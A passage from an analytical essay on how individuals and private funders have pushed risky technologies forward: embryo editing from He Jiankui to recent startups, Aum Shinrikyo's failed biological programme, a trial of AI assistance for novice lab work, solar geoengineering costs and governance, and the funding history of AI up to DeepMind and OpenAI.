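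This weakened the kind of control the NIH used in 1976. A funder can stop research by withholding a grant only if the researcher needs the money and the funder knows what it is for. Informal pressure did not work either. Vermeer notes that other researchers knew of He's plans and did not stop him. Many laboratories could have done what He did, so this was close to a pure case of the unilateralist's curse.

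A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019. Scientists condemned him, partly because CRISPR could cause damage he had no reliable way to rule out. Hunt (2026) reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that in later studies of embryos, CRISPR sometimes caused large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome. Some leading scientists wanted a new moratorium, while others thought it unhelpful. Expert bodies convened by the national academies and the World Health Organization declined to recommend a strict moratorium and proposed conditions for any future trial.

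He made several first choices alone, including the gene, the purpose and the secrecy, but few of them lasted. Later developers have mostly said they want to correct mutations that cause serious disease, and they have promised openness. His case shows that a cheap technique can let one person act first, but states and scientific bodies still decided whether others could lawfully follow him.

### The embryo-editing companies

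By 2025 private investors were paying for new attempts. The best-funded known company is Preventive, in San Francisco, which had raised about $30 million, according to Business Standard (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Its backers include Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington trained in CRISPR research and worked with Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the method. The company says it will not begin human trials until it has established safety.

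Two other companies closed quickly. Bootstrap Bio, in California, was still seeking money in June 2025, when Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing* (2025) described its interest in enhancing desirable traits as well as preventing disease. According to a report excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, the company planned trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, but it stopped operating in late 2025. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, had recruited a fertility doctor and two reproductive biologists from a primate research centre, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. Its co-founder Cathy Tie announced that it had closed in March 2026 because of a conflict between the founders.

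Tie then started Origin Genomics, also in New York. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), she describes tests of gene editors on stem cells from embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases. One couple, Nicole and Asaf Ezra, donated three embryos and invested in the company. They want a healthy child of their own and hope to avoid passing on a mutation that leads to bowel cancer, so their motive differs from Altman's and from that of an ordinary venture fund.

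Some enthusiasts want to engineer children who are smarter and stronger as well as healthier. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 where many of the roughly 100 attendees were interested in this. They included scientists, investors, prospective parents and members of an online community interested in the risks of AI. The group helped people with an unusual aim find each other, as the early rocket societies had. Its members could seek support from wealthy private patrons, whereas the German rocket enthusiasts turned to the army.

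The law remains the main obstacle. Hunt counts 70 countries that prohibit heritable editing. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering an application to test it in pregnancy, and Tie hopes that Origin's data will persuade legislators to lift the ban. R. Alta Charo, a law professor who advises governments and companies, fears that patients will travel to clinics in countries with looser rules. Preventive has looked at the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal, the reporter Katherine Long told KQED. A well-funded company can therefore stay in business despite a ban in one country by working in another.

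Harrington has suggested that editing might one day cost $2,000 to $5,000 per treatment cycle, but that is the cost of using the method. The development cost includes finding out whether it is safe, and Preventive's $30 million is at most half the Army's grant to Langley as a share of output. Meanwhile, university laboratories have done much of the basic work. Hunt reports that two studies published in 2026 used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, to edit embryos more precisely than CRISPR-Cas9 had.

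A careful developer will spend far more than a careless one before attempting a pregnancy. If ten years of safety studies cost $100 million and the procedure itself costs $100,000, someone who skips the studies can go first for about a thousandth of the money. The cost of developing such a technology therefore depends partly on the developer's standards, and cheap early access gives an advantage to developers with the lowest standards.

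### Money without skill

Vermeer classes genetic engineering as a technology without high barriers to competing in its development. The financial barriers may not be high, but biology also requires practical skill, which people acquire slowly and often from one another. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had money, but its biological weapons programme failed because it lacked this skill.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the head of its biological work had studied veterinary medicine and virology, and that another senior member was a doctor. Yet its biological attacks in the early 1990s appear to have harmed no one. Its chemical attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical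 Terrorism Threat* (2011).

Much of the evidence comes from interviews that Danzig, Sageman and Leighton held with former cult members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). At the study's launch, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that working with bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The cult's lead biologist, a virologist, lacked it. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, agrees that this tacit knowledge mattered but also blames the cult's bungling. Leaders exaggerated their progress to please their guru, and fear of the police interrupted the work. Because this is a single case of a very strange group, it doesn't show how a more competent group would have done.

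Comparing Aum with Preventive suggests when money can make up for a lack of skill. Preventive can advertise for specialists, show them its plans and offer them a respectable job, whereas Aum could not recruit openly for what it wanted to do. Outsiders can buy expertise only if experts will take their money, so an unusual aim can make a technology harder for them to develop even when the equipment is cheap.

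### A trial of novices with AI help

A randomised trial gives better evidence about skill, because it removed most of the financial barrier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience had free use of an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together represented work in virology, using a harmless stand-in. They received training only in safety and the use of AI systems. The trial assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

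Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Only nine of the 153 people in the two groups succeeded, although they all had free space, equipment and materials.

AI may still have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show the work instead of describing it.

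The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core sequence, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants also did the tasks separately and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the results are weak evidence about whether a novice could complete a whole project alone. Most importantly, the trial tested models from mid-2025. Developers have since released much more capable ones, and people have had more practice using them.

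The cell-growing results also show that skill is an uneven barrier. The researchers expected growing cells to be hard without a teacher, but about 62% of all participants managed it. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, worries that further discoveries will eventually produce a "recipe for ruin", a cheap procedure that a small group with ordinary education could follow to cause a catastrophe. He says nobody knows of one today but thinks one is likely to be found. Within a few years, CRISPR turned a difficult kind of gene editing into routine work for trained biologists. If tools or AI systems made such work routine for untrained people, universities and companies would lose much of the advantage they now get from employing people who know how to do it.

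## Solar geoengineering: cheap on paper, and still not deployed

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. In its most studied form, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or fine particles about 20 kilometres up to form a thin reflective haze. Particles at that height stay up for 12 to 18 months, whereas pollution in the lower atmosphere falls out within days or weeks (Roberts 2026, *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*).

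The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines showed that the principle works by cooling the planet roughly half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Nobody has yet built a system that can deliver material on that scale every year, so almost all of the development cost is in scaling up.

### What the estimates include

The best-known estimate is in Smith and Wagner's *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs* (2018). They imagined a programme starting in 2033 that would halve the rate of further warming, and asked aircraft and engine makers how to carry the sulphur. An influential earlier study had suggested modified business jets, but the manufacturers said those could not fly above about 16 kilometres. Smith and Wagner therefore proposed a new aircraft, about as heavy as a large narrow-body airliner but with twice the wing area and four engines instead of two.

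Developing the aircraft would cost about $2.35 billion, including an airframe budget doubled to allow for overruns. The first planes and other preparations would bring the total to about $3.6 billion before the programme began. As a share of American output, that is equivalent to about $5 billion today, or a fiftieth of the cost of the atomic bomb. Running costs would then average $2.25 billion a year over 15 years. By the end of that period, 95 aircraft would be keeping the planet about 0.3°C cooler than it would otherwise be.

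Later estimates are higher, partly because they assume more cooling. *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020) gives about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided. *Re-examining the cost of stratospheric aerosol injection* warns that published estimates are few and tend to be optimistic. In *From Particles to Policy* (2026), Yahav, Spector and colleagues give figures for manufactured particles instead of sulphur. Three of the four researchers work for Stardust, a company developing such particles, and the fourth advises it.

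Some of these papers measure the effect in watts of sunlight reflected per square metre. The table converts those figures to degrees using Smith and Wagner's assumption that reflecting one watt per square metre lowers the temperature by 0.8°C.

| Estimate | Cooling | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and Wagner | 0.3°C by year 15 | $2.25 billion on average |
| *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* | 1°C | $18 billion |
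| Yahav and colleagues, smaller programme | about 0.6°C | $25 billion |
| Yahav and colleagues, full programme | about 2°C | $100 billion |
| *Re-examining the cost of stratospheric aerosol injection* | about 1.6°C | could reach $100 billion |

Stardust's figures are high mainly because of the material. Yahav and colleagues assume that the particles cost $5 a kilogram, while Smith and Wagner assume 10 cents for sulphur. The size of the fleet needed is uncertain. Yahav and colleagues expect 500 aircraft to deliver 5 million tonnes a year, but another Stardust paper, *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (2026), gives a figure of 10 million tonnes for the same number of aircraft.

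Even the highest of these costs is small compared with the cost of warming or of cutting emissions. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so if a degree of warming reduced it by only 1%, the loss would be $1.2 trillion a year, more than 60 times the $18 billion cost of avoiding that degree. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) cites an estimate of $4 trillion a year for reaching net zero emissions. Aerosol injection is not a substitute for reaching net zero, because it leaves the greenhouse gases in the air.

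Several people now have fortunes above $200 billion, and any of them could pay for Smith and Wagner's whole programme, which would cost roughly $36 billion including preparations. A fortune of $200 billion would fund a programme costing $18 billion a year for about 11 years, or one costing $100 billion a year for two. *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* concludes that a programme with a substantial effect is "well beyond the financial reach of individuals". That seems right for the decades the paper considers, but too strong for the richest people over a few years.

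### The free driver and Greenfinger

Countries that cut their emissions face a free-rider problem, because each would prefer the others to pay. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that geoengineering also creates a "free driver" problem. It is so cheap that a state that believed itself in danger could act alone. If every country can add cooling and none can remove it, the country that wants the most cooling sets the level for all.

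Suppose that country A wants 0.1°C of cooling, B wants 0.5°C and C wants 1.5°C, and that all three can easily afford it. Whatever A and B do, C tops up the total to 1.5°C. Let the harm to each country be the square of the gap between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets. At 1.5°C, the harm is 1.96 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, a total of 2.96. At 0.7°C, the average of the three preferences, the total would be 1.04. C's freedom to act alone therefore nearly triples the harm. The countries want different amounts of cooling, but none of them has misjudged anything, unlike the decisive actor in the unilateralist's curse.

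The cost determines which country is the driver, the one that sets the amount of cooling. At $18 billion a year per degree, the 1.5°C of cooling that country C prefers costs $27 billion a year. If C can't afford that but country B can pay $9 billion a year, the world gets only 0.5°C.

Weitzman's remedy was to require a supermajority vote for more cooling. If two of the three countries had to agree to each increase, they would stop at 0.5°C, because A and B would both oppose going further. If all three had to agree, they would stop at 0.1°C. The best threshold depends on whether too much cooling does more harm than too little.

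David Victor, an American political scientist, extended the worry to individuals. In *On the Regulation of Geo-engineering* (2008), he imagined a "Greenfinger", a rich, self-appointed protector of the planet who acts alone. He wanted norms for deployment to be set soon but doubted that treaties could set them. EDF, an American environmental group, later claimed in a blog post that an island nation "or a billionaire greenfinger" could pay for a sun shield.

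### Why paying for it is not enough

A Greenfinger would need aircraft that nobody sells, and Smith and Wagner allow seven years to develop them. The programme would be impossible to hide, with about 4,000 flights in its first year and 60,000 in its fifteenth. The planes would work best from bases near 15 and 30 degrees north and south of the equator. No single country covers that range, which stretches from about the latitude of Houston to that of northern Uruguay. Flying to those latitudes from one Pacific island would roughly double the cost. Other governments would have years to refuse landing rights, block the sale of engines or arrest the person responsible.

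Balloons would not require a new aircraft, but Smith and Wagner estimate that they would cost about 28 times as much per tonne as the plane. Using balloons to deliver the 200,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide planned for the first year would cost around $8 billion and cool the planet by 0.02°C.

States are better placed than individuals to deploy solar geoengineering, but few could do so against other nations' wishes. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) considers a programme to cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century, which would need a hundred or more specialised aircraft. According to the Salata Institute's summary, *New paper*, the paper concludes that only the United States and China could do this over other nations' objections. The political analyst Jeffrey Nielsen (2025) thinks the European Union and India could also act without full global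 consent, but agrees that only the United States and China could act alone on a large scale.

Smith and Wagner's own list is much longer. They wrote that dozens of countries had the money and expertise, and that around 50 had military budgets above $3 billion. The two lists differ because a country may be able to buy a fleet but unable to withstand sanctions or an attack on its airfields. However, the power to stop a programme is useful only if strong states agree to use it. According to The Wire China (2022), stopping a rogue actor would probably be impossible unless the United States and China worked together, and their cooperation on the subject was poor.

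The quoted costs are also incomplete. Legal Planet's *Don't Believe Everything That You Read* (2018) objected that the relevant costs include more than deployment, and reported that Wagner agreed. Smith and Wagner had excluded monitoring, for which they suggested a rough figure of $3 billion a year, more than the cost of the flights. They had also excluded compensation for countries that blamed the programme for a drought, and the cost of retaliation, which could include trade sanctions or attempts to cancel the cooling by releasing warming gases.

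The longest commitment arises because greenhouse gases keep accumulating while the haze masks their warming. Yahav and colleagues note that the cooling would disappear within one to three years of an abrupt halt, and the suppressed warming would arrive too fast for many societies and ecosystems to adapt. A programme that costs $18 billion a year would cost $1.35 trillion over 75 years. A billionaire cannot guarantee payment for that long, and even a state would find it dangerous to stop, so a large deployment would create an unusually strong lock-in.

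These objections apply mainly to a large and lasting programme. Someone who wanted publicity or hoped to force governments to respond could release a tiny amount of material for very little money.

### A startup with balloons and a university without a flight

Make Sunsets, a small American startup, did this in 2022. Its co-founder Luke Iseman launched weather balloons from Mexico without permission. They carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide. The company then sold "cooling credits" to pay for more launches. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments. Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency demanded details of them in 2025. By December 2026 the company had 13 months of cash left, according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026).

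Researchers at Harvard had tried to proceed more carefully. Their experiment, SCoPEx, would have used a balloon to release a small amount of calcium carbonate dust and measure how it behaved. They planned a first flight in Sweden in 2021 to test the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, were among those who objected to manipulating the atmosphere and said it would not address the causes of climate change. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. Marcus's *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* describes a 2024 test in Alameda, California, that sprayed sea salt from an old aircraft carrier. Residents said nobody had consulted them and quickly stopped the test.

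Harvard had far more money and expertise than Make Sunsets, but it also had an advisory committee and a reputation to protect. Make Sunsets went first because it did not ask for permission. Its balloons had no measurable effect on the climate, though, and produced much less scientific information than Harvard's experiment might have.

### Stardust and the British programme

Stardust, which three physicists founded in 2023, is a more serious attempt by a private company. Two of the founders, Yanai Yedvab and Amyad Spector, had worked for the Israeli government, and the third, Eli Waxman, had been chief scientist of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission. They had no public mandate to work on the climate. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that the company has raised $75 million, including $60 million in a round led by the venture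 firm Lowercarbon Capital. Exor, the investment company of Italy's Agnelli family, is also an investor.

That money is about 2% of what Smith and Wagner thought a programme would need before its first flight. Stardust does not plan to pay for the rest. It is developing particles, equipment to disperse them and ways to monitor them, and it wants governments as customers. Yahav and colleagues say full deployment is "firmly in the domain of state-level infrastructure" and call deployment premature.

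Critics have objected to the profit motive and the secrecy. Cynthia Scharf of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, complained in early 2026 that nobody knew what Stardust meant to put into the stratosphere. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported that outdoor tests could start that April. But Yedvab had told *The Atlantic* that the company would run no field tests until specific rules existed, according to Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026). He also promised details of the particle within months, and the company published a paper on the particle's design in June.

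The British government entered the field through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which it set up to fund risky research. In 2025 ARIA committed about £57 million (roughly $75 million) to research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. Stardust, a startup with no product, has raised about the same amount. ARIA's programme is one of the largest public ones in the world, but it spreads its budget over about 20 projects and several methods of cooling.

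### How much control the outsiders have

Private money has had the most influence over research. Hundreds of academics signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding, and many governments have been reluctant to pay for the research anyway. Philanthropists have filled some of the gap. *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026* (Martin, Elliott and van Osdol, 2026) describes how a part-time project grew in two years into a portfolio of research programmes at Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit. Another nonprofit, Reflective, has published a database of what scientists still need to find out, including a factor-of-two disagreement about basic aerosol physics. Such a database can guide other people's research at little cost.

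In October 2026 the Renaissance programme brought more than 250 people to a summit in Reykjavik, with private foundations among the sponsors. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) found the field still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Private funders can choose which projects to support, but they have not persuaded everyone else to accept the results. David Keith, who worked on the Harvard experiment, told a New York panel in September 2026 that decades of research had found no "showstopper" risks from modest, balanced cooling. He thought the field needed trusted assessment more than new science.

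Outsiders have had less success shaping the rules. Make Sunsets provoked Mexico's ban, the opposite of what it wanted. Tennessee and Florida have since passed their own bans. A decision under the UN biodiversity convention discourages large-scale use, but it is not binding and allows small experiments, and the United States never joined the convention. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that governance is lagging while states and companies increasingly look for a strategic advantage.

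Stardust has tried to influence future rules through the design of its particles. Yahav and colleagues propose that each batch carry a chemical signature, so that inspectors could sample the stratosphere, tell who had released what, and detect cheating more easily. This would also favour Stardust, because the method requires manufactured particles rather than ordinary sulphur dioxide, which anyone can buy. If governments required traceable particles, a private company's early choice could shape the technology for decades. No government has yet adopted the idea.

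Nobody has deployed solar geoengineering, so nobody controls its deployment. Cost does not easily explain why it hasn't been deployed. If 50 countries could afford a programme and each independently had a 1% chance of starting one in any year, the chance that none would start one in eight years would be under 2%. Yet no country is known to have started one since Smith and Wagner published their estimate in 2018. Either the chance for each country is far below 1%, or governments are holding back for the same reasons, such as fear of retaliation and doubts about the science. A government that changed its mind could now buy research from Stardust, but it would still have to supply the aircraft, the bases and most of the money.

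## Advanced AI before 2019: how outsiders entered while research was cheap

In September 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity in New York, to pay for a summer study at Dartmouth College. Their application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955), contains the first known use of the term "artificial intelligence". They wanted ten people to spend two months working on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. They asked for $13,500, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, and the foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks. Robert Morison, the official who dealt with them, called the grant a "modest gamble" on ideas that were still hard to grasp. The same share of American output would be about $500,000 today, less than half of what the Wrights' work cost.

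The four had an unusual aim but good credentials. John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth, Marvin Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard, and Nathaniel Rochester had designed a computer for IBM. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories was already famous for his theory of information. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the foundation would probably not have taken much notice of McCarthy without Shannon. IBM and Bell Laboratories also supported their own researchers who attended, so large firms were involved in the field from its first summer.

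### Military money for a cheap science

AI researchers needed little except salaries and time on a computer, but in the 1950s computers were very expensive and the armed forces paid for most of them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote one of the first successful AI programs, which proved theorems in logic, on a machine that the Air Force had funded. In 1957 McCarthy and Minsky set up an AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) through a spoken agreement with the head of a military-funded laboratory. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch, and they agreed to help supervise six graduate students.

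The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened a computing office in 1962 and became the main funder of AI research. One project it funded at MIT had an annual budget of $2.3 million and spent about a third of that on AI. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* reports that ARPA was said to spend more on AI than the rest of the world combined, though the sums were small compared with other military spending on computing. ARPA funded well-connected groups without formal competition and did not require specific results.

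Historians disagree about how much this patron shaped the research. Some argue that AI served American military power from the start. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* instead describes the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who spent a little of the Cold War budget on their own obsessions. The early record mostly supports the second view on research topics, since the groups chose many of their own problems. But ARPA decided which universities could work on a large scale, and it favoured MIT, Stanford and later Carnegie Mellon.

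In 1969 Congress restricted military funding to research with a direct military use. In 1971 ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to developing computers that could understand speech. One system came close to the target and may have exceeded it, but the agency and the researchers had not agreed in advance how to test it. After a dispute about the results, the agency dropped the planned second phase. In 1983 it announced a $1 billion, ten-year programme with three military applications, among them a self-driving land vehicle and an electronic assistant for pilots. Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, but contractors struggled to meet the programme's milestones and officials became more interested in other kinds of computing.

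For about thirty years, then, AI depended mainly on the state, even though it was much cheaper than bombs or Moon rockets. It had few commercial products that might have attracted other backers. Outsiders could think about machine intelligence without funding, but testing an idea usually required an institution's computer.

### How neural networks survived on small grants

Neural networks, which now dominate AI, were out of favour with the leading laboratories for decades. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns from examples by changing the strength of the connections, called weights. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built an early one with Navy money in the 1950s. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon preferred programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. Hsu (2025) explains in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that most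 AI researchers had rejected neural networks by the early 1970s because simple ones had serious limitations and nobody had a good way to train more complicated ones.

Cognitive scientists in San Diego, who were interested in how minds work, revived the idea in the 1980s. One of them, the British researcher Geoffrey Hinton, showed with two colleagues in 1986 that a method called backpropagation could train networks with several layers. The method compares a network's answer with the correct one, then works backwards from the last layer, adjusting each weight to reduce the error.

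Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked the military's role in American AI. A Canadian research council and CIFAR, an institute that supports long-term research, helped fund his work. In 2004 CIFAR accepted a proposal from Hinton and others for a programme on neural computation, which he led for ten years. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, reports that its first summer school had 28 students. CIFAR has reason to emphasise its own role, but the programme did bring together a small group that included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two other leading neural network researchers.

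Small grants were enough because small networks could produce useful results. While working with Hinton in Toronto, LeCun showed that one type of network was very good at reading handwritten numbers. Like the Wrights' gliders, small networks let researchers test the principle before they had a powerful machine.

The necessary computing power eventually came from the games industry. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and a computer can do many of these multiplications at once. Chips for three-dimensional graphics do the same kind of arithmetic. The American company Nvidia sold these chips to video-game players in large numbers, which paid for their development. In 2007 it released software that made the chips easier to program for other purposes, and a student could then buy that computing power for the price of a games accessory.

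### AlexNet and the rush to hire its authors

Two of Hinton's students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, used this hardware to enter an image-recognition contest in 2012. Sutskever believed that networks would improve with more data, and he could test this on a new collection of pictures called ImageNet. Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and her students had spent years gathering the pictures from the internet and paying online workers to label them. The contest used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories.

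Krizhevsky trained the network, later named AlexNet, in his bedroom at his parents' house on two Nvidia cards that cost about $500 each. Each training run took five or six days, and he spent a year adjusting the design and retraining it. The contest allowed each program five guesses about what a picture showed. AlexNet's guesses were all wrong for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry.

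Before adjusting for inflation, the two cards cost about the same as the Wrights' whole programme. As a share of economic output, however, the cards would cost less than $2,000 today, compared with more than $1 million for the Wrights' programme. The figure for the cards excludes the students' pay and the far larger effort that went into ImageNet and Nvidia's chips. The three researchers also belonged to a leading university, so they were outsiders to mainstream AI more than outsiders in general. In 2011, a Swiss laboratory's network, also trained on graphics cards, had already won four contests with smaller sets of images.

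AlexNet showed that an approach from the 1980s could beat its rivals given enough data and computing power. Large firms had more of both than any university, so this gave them a reason to spend heavily. Although the demonstration was cheap, it suggested that scaling up would favor whoever had the most money.

The firms responded within months of Krizhevsky presenting the result in October 2012. That December, according to a company blog from 3M, Hinton auctioned DNNresearch, a company he had just formed with the two students, and received bids from Google, Microsoft, the Chinese firm Baidu and a small London company called DeepMind. Google won with $44 million and completed the purchase in March 2013. Peter Norvig of Google told MIT Technology Review that the company had attracted Hinton by offering to let him run models a hundred times bigger than anyone else's. Braun (2014) noted that LeCun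 had joined Facebook in December 2013 to run a new research centre and Amazon had also opened a laboratory.

### DeepMind: general intelligence as a business plan

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, started DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher, and Mustafa Suleyman, who had worked on social policy. They openly set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn almost any intellectual task that people can do. Most AI researchers then considered this goal fanciful.

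Legg also thought such a system might be extremely dangerous. In a 2011 interview for the online forum LessWrong, he gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and called it "my number 1 risk for this century".

These beliefs were common among transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome their biological limits, and in a small circle worried about AI risk. The two groups met at the Singularity Summit, which the nonprofit Singularity Institute organised. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, argued that an AI much cleverer than people could destroy them unless its designers solved hard problems first. According to *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the summit, mainly to get a minute with Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley investor who supported the institute.

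Thiel's fund invested early in DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who ran SpaceX and Tesla, invested later. So did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who feared AI and advised the company. In a reply to the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn said his fund had missed the first round and ended up with about 1% of the shares. People worried about AI risk gave DeepMind introductions and some of its money, but Tallinn's stake was too small for him to direct the company.

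By the end of 2013 DeepMind had built a program that learned to play video games such as *Pong* and *Breakout* without being given the rules. The company had little to sell, but several rich buyers wanted it. A LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis reports that Facebook offered more than Google. Hassabis turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg, its head, did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk tried to stop the sale to Google and buy DeepMind himself. Business Insider, drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, attributes the attempt to his distrust of Larry Page, then Google's chief executive.

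Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) put the price at more than $500 million, and later accounts give $650 million. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent misuse of the technology. The founders could obtain this unusual promise because rival buyers were competing for the company, but after the sale they had only one owner. Google never published a list of the board's members.

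Money was an important reason for DeepMind's sale to Google. According to Mallaby, as reported in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Hassabis knew that whoever could afford to keep going would win. DeepMind's expenses in 2017 were about $440 million, which a small company relying on venture investors would have found hard to sustain without a product.

### OpenAI: a billion dollars pledged

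The sale to Google helped bring about a rival, OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk about a possible "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In June he suggested that a foundation own the technology, with five people governing it, and that safety be a "first-class requirement". Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the exchange public.

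Altman and Musk announced OpenAI in December 2015, with Sutskever as research director and the engineer Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. They said they had made it a nonprofit so that a need for financial return would not constrain the research, and they promised to publish widely. Altman shared some of the risk circle's fears. He had written that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and in 2023 he said Yudkowsky had played an important part in the decision to start OpenAI.

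The announcement listed $1 billion in commitments from Musk, Altman, Thiel, Amazon's cloud-computing business and others. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. According to emails that OpenAI published in 2024, Musk wanted a much larger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI says the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, together about 14% of the announced sum. The donors did not necessarily break their promises, because OpenAI had said in the announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in its first few years.

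One donor, Open Philanthropy, gained a formal say in OpenAI in 2017, when it granted the organisation $30 million over three years and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. Open Philanthropy was concerned about AI risk. Musk left the board in early 2018 after failing to gain control of the organisation. OpenAI spent roughly $30 million in 2017, about a fifteenth of DeepMind's expenses, and its leaders had already concluded that they would need billions. In 2019 it added a profit-making arm to raise the money.

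| Spending or grant | Amount at the time | Same share of US output today |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth grant, 1956 | $7,500 | $500,000 |
| ARPA speech research, 1971–1976 | $15 million | $320 million |
| Federal AI research, 1988 alone | $274 million | $1.6 billion |
| AlexNet's two graphics cards, 2012 | $1,000 | under $2,000 |
| DeepMind's expenses, 2017 alone | $440 million | $670 million |
| Donations to the OpenAI nonprofit | about $135 million | about $200 million |

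The American government could have paid any of these sums. In 2018 DARPA announced a $2 billion AI campaign, and the year before, the Chinese government had published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Yet Leung (2019) observed in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* that private money increasingly funded the leading laboratories, most of which belonged to firms. Companies took this role because they now had uses for AI and the money to hire the people who understood it, not because the research had become too expensive for the state.

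### What the founders set

The founders' most lasting choice was their goal of building general intelligence. DeepMind and OpenAI made it respectable for a laboratory to declare that goal, and talented researchers joined them because of it. In January 2024 Zuckerberg, whose lack of conviction had put Hassabis off ten years earlier, announced that Meta would build general intelligence too.

The founders also cited safety as a reason to build the technology. They argued that if somebody was going to develop a dangerous machine anyway, a careful group should do it first. The refugee physicists had reasoned similarly about Germany in 1939. But each careful group adds another competitor and may make the others hurry. OpenAI, for example, was a response to Google's purchase of a company whose founders were also worried about safety.

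The concern did affect the technology's design. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. They wanted to teach machines goals that are hard to write down as rules. Developers later used versions of this method to make chatbots helpful and to discourage harmful answers.

The founders' governance arrangements were easier to change. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. No outside body could enforce that promise. DeepMind's ethics board likewise depended on Google's willingness to use it.

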